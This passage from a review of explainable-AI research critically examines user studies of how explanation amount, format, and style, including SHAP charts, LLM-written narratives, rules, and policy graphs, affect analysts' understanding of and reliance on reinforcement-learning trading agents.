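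High trust ratings are not evidence that explanations improve decisions. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes several studies in which participants' stated trust did not match their behaviour. The fraud analysts also became more confident when given explanations, but their decisions did not improve. The same caution applies to the trust ratings in the 2026 Malta study of explanations for RL trading.

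Asking people whether their trust is justified does not show whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system they chose. Those who trusted it more were more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who believed this said they relied on it more (0.60). As Rehman acknowledges, people who trust a system too much may feel sure of their trust, and the survey did not measure how well the systems performed. A trading study has a record of the agent's performance, so researchers can ask analysts to estimate how many of its last 40 recommendations were right and check their answers against the true number.

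## Comparing amounts and formats of explanation

A developer who wants analysts to better understand the sale of Alder can give them more information or present the same information differently. Researchers who test a new explanation often change both the amount and the format, so they can't tell which change affected the result.

### Amount and format

A panel can explain more in several ways. It can show attribution scores for more inputs, such as twenty instead of six. It can combine kinds of explanation, such as attribution scores and a counterfactual. It can also cover more of the agent's behaviour, from one decision (a local explanation) to the whole policy (a global explanation). Format is how the content is presented to analysts, such as in a chart, a set of rules, a text or a mixture.

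Suppose one group of analysts sees a chart of the expected return and risk behind the sale of Alder, while another reads a text that covers both and adds that trading costs discourage small purchases. Both groups then predict what the agent would have done if the fund had held only 6% of Alder. With the chart, 60% are right, and with the text, 76%. The developer might conclude that analysts understand texts better than charts, but an experiment with four versions would lead to a different conclusion.

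| Correct predictions (invented) | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Return and risk | 60% | 62% |
| Return, risk and trading costs | 74% | 76% |

Adding trading costs to the explanation raises accuracy by 14 points in either format, while changing the format from chart to text raises it by only 2. The experiment with two versions changed both at once, and the entire 16-point gain was attributed to the text format.

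The experimenter can keep the content equal by listing every fact that one version conveys and checking that the other conveys it too. This is difficult because charts and text tend to convey different things. A chart of ten scores shows their exact order, which is missing from a text that mentions "mainly volatility". A text often includes a conclusion, such as "the agent sold to reduce risk", that readers of a chart must draw themselves. The experimenter could print the same conclusion as a caption under the chart.

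Format and amount may also affect each other. A text might help only when there is a lot to explain. If $N$ independent decisions are split equally among the four versions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single decision's score, then

$$V_{\text{format}} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad V_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

where the interaction is the effect of the text with the extra content minus its effect without. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many decisions as detecting an equally large effect of format. A small study that finds a format helpful only under certain conditions needs to be read with this in mind.

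*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* shows how hard it is to separate amount from format. In its first experiment, 20 participants answered six questions about a team of robots with each of two summaries. One was a separate flowchart for each robot. The other merged the robots' behaviour into a table of which robot does which task, a list of rules about the order of tasks, and the three most frequent joint plans. Participants got an average of 4.25 questions right with the merged summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01), and took about the same time with both.

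The merged summary can be far shorter than the flowcharts. In a test without users, on nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram behind it had 8 nodes on average, compared with 534 in the flowcharts. The merged summary also contained information about joint plans that the flowcharts lacked. Each flowchart highlighted one robot's most likely sequence of tasks, and combining these sequences does not necessarily give the team's most likely plan. The merged summary's better scores could therefore come from its shorter length, its different layout or the information about joint plans.

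In the second experiment, with 21 participants, the old explanations listed only tasks that were certainly necessary, while the new ones also listed tasks that might be. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations depending on the type of question. Effects this large are unusual, and probably arose because the new explanations contained answers that the old ones left out. The extra content did not slow participants down.

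### Charts and narratives for a trading agent

Portelli's master's dissertation from Malta, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (2026), is the closest to an analyst's situation, because its participants looked at explanations of RL trading agents. Portelli trained four agents with different RL algorithms on the thirty Dow Jones stocks. On data from July 2020 to June 2021, three of the four had better risk-adjusted returns than buying and holding the index.

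The dissertation also has useful evidence on how many inputs an explanation would have to list. If $\phi_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest of $n$ attribution scores, ignoring signs, the $k$ largest cover this share of the total:

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\phi_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{(i)}|}$$

Portelli measured how strongly each agent's output responded to small changes in each input, averaged over the test period. The ten most influential inputs accounted for 8.3% to 9.7% of total sensitivity, and the top twenty for 14.1% to 16.6%. A chart of ten inputs would therefore leave out more than 90% of these agents' average sensitivity. A few inputs may still dominate on a particular day, but an analyst who sees six coloured features should not assume that they account for most of a trade.

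An explanation can group inputs instead of listing more of them. Portelli combined inputs into families such as momentum, volatility and trend, which made the results of different methods agree more. When Portelli related attribution scores to returns, SHAP and a gradient-based method ranked the individual inputs in almost unrelated orders (correlations of −0.12 to 0.05). For families, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.67, although rankings of a few families can easily agree by chance. An analyst who sees only families also cannot tell which stock's volatility prompted a trade.

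The surrogate trees simplified the agents even more. Portelli reduced each day's trades to a single label (buy, hold or sell) based on the average action across all stocks, then fitted a small tree to predict the label. The trees matched the agents on 48.6% to 58.2% of 251 days. Always predicting an agent's most common label would have matched on 34% to 45% of days, so the trees did capture some of the agents' behavior. They could not have explained the sale of a single stock such as Alder, though, because a label describes the whole portfolio. The trees' match rates may also be too high. The published shares of buy, hold and sell are identical for the days used to fit the trees and the days used to evaluate them, which suggests they were the same days.

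Twelve novices took part in the user study, all of whom had studied finance, worked in a related industry or traded stocks. They looked at seven cards, each with a chart and a narrative that a language model had written from the same material. They always saw the chart first, then the narrative, and then answered questions. At the end they rated the explanations as a whole, and the average ratings out of 5 were 4.08 for clarity, 3.92 for actionability (whether they could act on the explanations) and 3.75 for trust.

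Participants were more cautious about individual cards. Their ratings averaged 3.13 for statements such as "I would trust this explanation in a real trading scenario" and 4.38 for statements about clarity. For each card, participants also chose the format they found easier to understand.

| Card | Chart | Narrative | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores over time | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
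| Surrogate tree | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs' contributions to reward over time | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stability of attribution scores | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Inputs' net contributions to reward | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Timeline of market conditions | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Comparison of the four agents | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| All cards | 29 | 13 | 39 | 3 |

Eleven of the twelve analysts said they would want charts with narratives in a real trading assistant, and one wanted narratives alone. But when they were asked about single cards, they found one format easier to understand on its own in 42 of the 84 choices, and they chose both in only 39. People may want both formats available without needing both every time. A developer could show the chart and let analysts open the narrative when they want it.

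The preference also depended on the purpose. Nobody chose charts alone for working out the agent's reasoning, while five chose narratives and seven chose both. Six chose charts alone for clarity, and one chose narratives alone. This makes sense because a chart of scores leaves readers to work out how the inputs led to a decision, while a surrogate tree sets out the steps.

These are preferences, and the dissertation describes no test with right and wrong answers. The study also had no control group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agents. The fixed order further weakens the comparison of formats. Participants always studied the chart before reading the narrative, so the narrative may have seemed clear partly because they had already seen the same material. Some participants said the narrative gave context to the chart, and some said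 that charts and rules were easy only "as long as you know what the indicators mean". If the narratives explained the indicators, a short glossary beside the chart might have worked as well.

The sample is also small. Eleven of the twelve people preferred the mixture, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to almost 100% for the share of similar people who would prefer it. Eight preferred the tree as a chart alone, which gives an interval of 35% to 90%.

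The tree card shows why an explanation needs to be accurate as well as clear. Its tree appears to be the one for the agent trained with the TD3 algorithm, and that tree had the wrong overall direction on 43% of days.

Another risk was that the narratives would mention an indicator that was not in the material for the decision. Portelli had three language models describe 144 trading situations and counted how often this happened. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 43.5%, depending on the model, the prompt and the intended reader. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate when it wrote counterfactual explanations for novices, while GPT-4o stayed below 15% with every prompt. The dissertation acknowledges that the count does not check whether the numbers are correct or the claims about causes are justified. A firm that adds narratives to its charts would need to check both.

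### Reasoning styles and the AI's confidence

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, measured decisions about stocks. The AI was a random forest, not an RL agent, and predicted whether each of four stocks would be higher or lower in seven days. The 184 participants were non-experts, about half with no trading experience and the rest with a little. Each decided twice whether to buy a stock with $100 and twice whether to sell $100 of a stock they already held. They received £5, plus 50 pence for each correct decision.

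On every trade, participants saw a price chart with five indicators, the AI's recommendation and its confidence. On three of the four trades they also saw an explanation, in a different style each time:

- An inductive explanation listed the three most similar past days, with the AI's prediction for each.
- An abductive explanation used SHAP scores to colour each indicator red if it pointed to a rise and blue if it pointed to a fall.
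- A deductive explanation gave a rule with thresholds for the most important indicators.

The explanations are named after kinds of reasoning. Induction generalises from examples, abduction looks for the most likely explanation of an observation, and deduction applies a general rule to a case. All three explanations appeared as tables, so the experiment is more about which content helps than about format.

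Cau and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI was right half the time. Its confidence was either low (12% to 55%) or high (75% to 90%). Combining correctness, confidence level and the four explanation conditions gave 16 combinations, with an average of about 46 of the 734 decisions in each. The figures marked "about" in the next table are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

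| Correct decisions | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52.4% | about 38% |
| Similar past days | about 49% | 43.0% |
| SHAP scores | about 39% | 52.5% |
| Rule | about 41% | 50.5% |

The regression estimates effects on the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision. At low confidence, SHAP changed it by −0.572, a decrease that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The interaction between SHAP and high confidence was 1.168 (p = 0.006). The effect of SHAP at high confidence is the sum of the two:

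$$-0.572 + 1.168 = 0.596, \qquad e^{0.596} \approx 1.8$$

When the AI was confident, the odds of deciding correctly were therefore about 1.8 times as high for people with SHAP scores as for people without an explanation. For rules, the interaction was 0.980 (p = 0.021), and the odds at high confidence were about 1.7 times as high. For similar past days, the interaction was 0.370 and not statistically significant.

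These ratios make the explanations look more helpful than they were. Someone who flipped a coin or followed every recommendation would have been right half the time. SHAP and rules raised people's accuracy to about that level from an unusually poor 38%. Averaged over both levels of confidence, people were right about 46% of the time with SHAP or rules and 45% with no explanation.

Cau and colleagues conclude that SHAP and rules worked better than similar past days when the AI's confidence was high, but they report no direct test of this. With about 92 decisions in each condition, the gap between 52.5% and 43.0% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The significant interactions show only that the effects of SHAP and rules changed with the AI's confidence.

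Their account of the change is plausible. If the indicators mostly agree, the model's confidence is high and its explanation contains a consistent argument that people can accept or reject. If the indicators conflict, the model's confidence is low and its explanation contains weak or contradictory arguments. Similar past days helped less, they suggest, because readers had to compare dates and indicators themselves, which took as much effort as studying the original chart.

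How often people followed the AI only partly fits this account. Most of these figures are also calculated from the coefficients.

| Followed the AI | No explanation | Similar past days | SHAP scores | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, AI right | 39% | 39% | 46% | 55% |
| High confidence, AI wrong | 63% | 53% | 41% | 54% |
| Low confidence, AI right | 46% | 46% | 33% | 39% |
| Low confidence, AI wrong | 37% | 48% | 52% | 55% |

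At high confidence, SHAP seems to have helped mainly by making people less willing to follow wrong advice. At low confidence, people with SHAP scores followed wrong advice more often and right advice less often than people without explanations. Cau and colleagues describe the increase in following wrong advice as overreliance, but both groups followed the AI about as often overall. The people with SHAP scores were worse at choosing when to rely on it, and a contradictory explanation could have confused them in this way.

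The strangest result is that people who saw no explanations followed a confident AI more often when it was wrong (63% of the time) than when it was right (39%). Perhaps the price charts in those cases happened to be misleading. One passage in the paper gives 32 cases in total, while another implies 32 for each stock. If there were only 32, each combination of confidence and correctness had just eight cases, and a few odd ones could have produced much of the pattern. The regression included no terms for differences between cases or between people, so its p-values are probably too small.

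When asked what had helped them decide, participants ranked the explanations last, below the price charts and the AI's prediction, whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

### Adding one explanation to another

Studies of RL agents outside finance have tested whether two explanations work better than one. The earliest, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), used four groups so that it could separate the effects of each explanation. Participants saw a saliency map, reward bars (a chart of the reward decomposition), both, or neither. The researchers then scored each participant's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent worked.

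People who saw both explanations scored higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), by about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. This doesn't establish that more explanation is better, because the reward bars may account for most of the difference. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't. The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086), with a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.7, so the maps may also have added something useful.

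In a later Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps identified the agent's goal no more often than they would have by guessing, which gives more reason to doubt such maps. For a portfolio agent, this suggests adding a reward decomposition before more attribution scores, although neither study involved trading.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) combined local and global explanations in *xSRL*. Their agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with the agents' actions. The local explanation gave two numbers for a particular situation, the agent's expected reward and its estimated risk. The global explanation was a graph of the whole policy, with groups of similar situations as nodes and the agent's actions as arrows between them. The combined explanation, xSRL, added the two numbers to the graph.

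The 270 participants, students and online workers, each saw one kind of explanation. They predicted what an agent would do in a risky situation, said why, and judged whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered these questions about both an unprotected agent and one with a safety mechanism.

| Correct answers | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agents | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
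| Protected agents | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

These results are better evidence for the graph than for the combination of explanations, although Shefin and colleagues say they confirm that the combination works best. For unprotected agents, people scored 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with the two numbers, and adding the numbers to the graph made no difference. For protected agents, the combination beat the graph by 3.7 points, or 209 correct answers against 199, with 90 people answering three questions each. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the paper reports no significance tests.

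When participants had to choose the safer of two agents, 84% were right with the graph, 81% with the combination and 70% with the numbers alone. The paper gives an accuracy of 40.2% for people who saw the graph of one protected agent, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the figure must be 67.8% to match the paper's average for the three protected agents. The misprint could mislead readers about the value of combining the formats.

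There was no group without explanations, and all participants watched videos in which the agent succeeded or failed. They may have answered some questions from the videos, especially the one about reaching the goal. The graphs also predicted individual moves poorly, matching the protected agents' actions in only about a third of steps. Participants could still do fairly well because most questions were about danger, motives and outcomes, for which a rough picture may be enough. An analyst could use such a graph to learn whether an agent usually cuts risk in a falling market, but it would not reliably predict whether the agent will hold 7% or 9% of Alder tomorrow.

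### When more explanation is worth the cost

More explanation seems to help when it lets people answer a question they could not answer before. The graph helped people judge an agent's behaviour under attack, and the merged summary showed how robots worked together. Adding two numbers to the graph had no clear benefit, perhaps because people could already answer most of the questions from the graph. Before adding a panel, a developer should therefore be able to name the question it will help answer and the analyst who has to answer it.

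An analyst approving one trade under time pressure probably needs very little explanation. For the sale of Alder, the short reward decomposition would be more useful than another ten attribution scores. The fraud experiments showed that even a useless panel takes time to read, and combining several kinds of explanation can increase mental effort. None of the combination studies here measured the added time or effort on a trading task. The robot experiments found no delay, but their participants were answering questions about an explanation and had no other decisions waiting.

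A global explanation is better suited to a weekly review, when the reviewer has time to study it and wants to know how the agent usually behaves, such as whether it sells whenever volatility jumps. Even then, more detail about the policy can distract people from its faults. In the UK credit experiment, consumers who also saw the algorithm's decision rule were worse at noticing that it relied on a single feature. A summary of a trading policy should probably come with a question about whether the policy makes sense, as well as whether the agent followed it.

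Narratives are most likely to be useful to someone who has to describe the agent's reasons to others, such as an analyst writing to a risk committee. The Malta novices relied on text for this. But a narrative that mentions the wrong indicator could end up in the committee's records, so the analyst should be able to see the scores each sentence is based on.

Cau and colleagues propose varying the amount of explanation with the AI's confidence and hiding explanations when confidence is low. In their data, showing SHAP explanations only at high confidence would have made about 52% of decisions correct, compared with 46% for always showing them and 45% for never showing them. The 52% estimate is optimistic because it comes from applying the rule to the same data used to devise it. The rule still needs to be tested on new cases.

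The rule is also harder to apply to an RL agent. A forecasting model's confidence is the estimated chance that its prediction is correct, but a portfolio weight has no correct value to be compared with. A developer could instead use the gap between the expected rewards of the two best actions, which was 1.5 basis points for Alder, or train several copies of the agent and measure how much they disagree. In a synthetic market, the experimenter can check whether either measure predicts poor decisions. Analysts would soon learn that a missing explanation means the agent is unsure, which could by itself make them more careful. The experiment would therefore need another group that sees both the explanation and a plain warning of low confidence.
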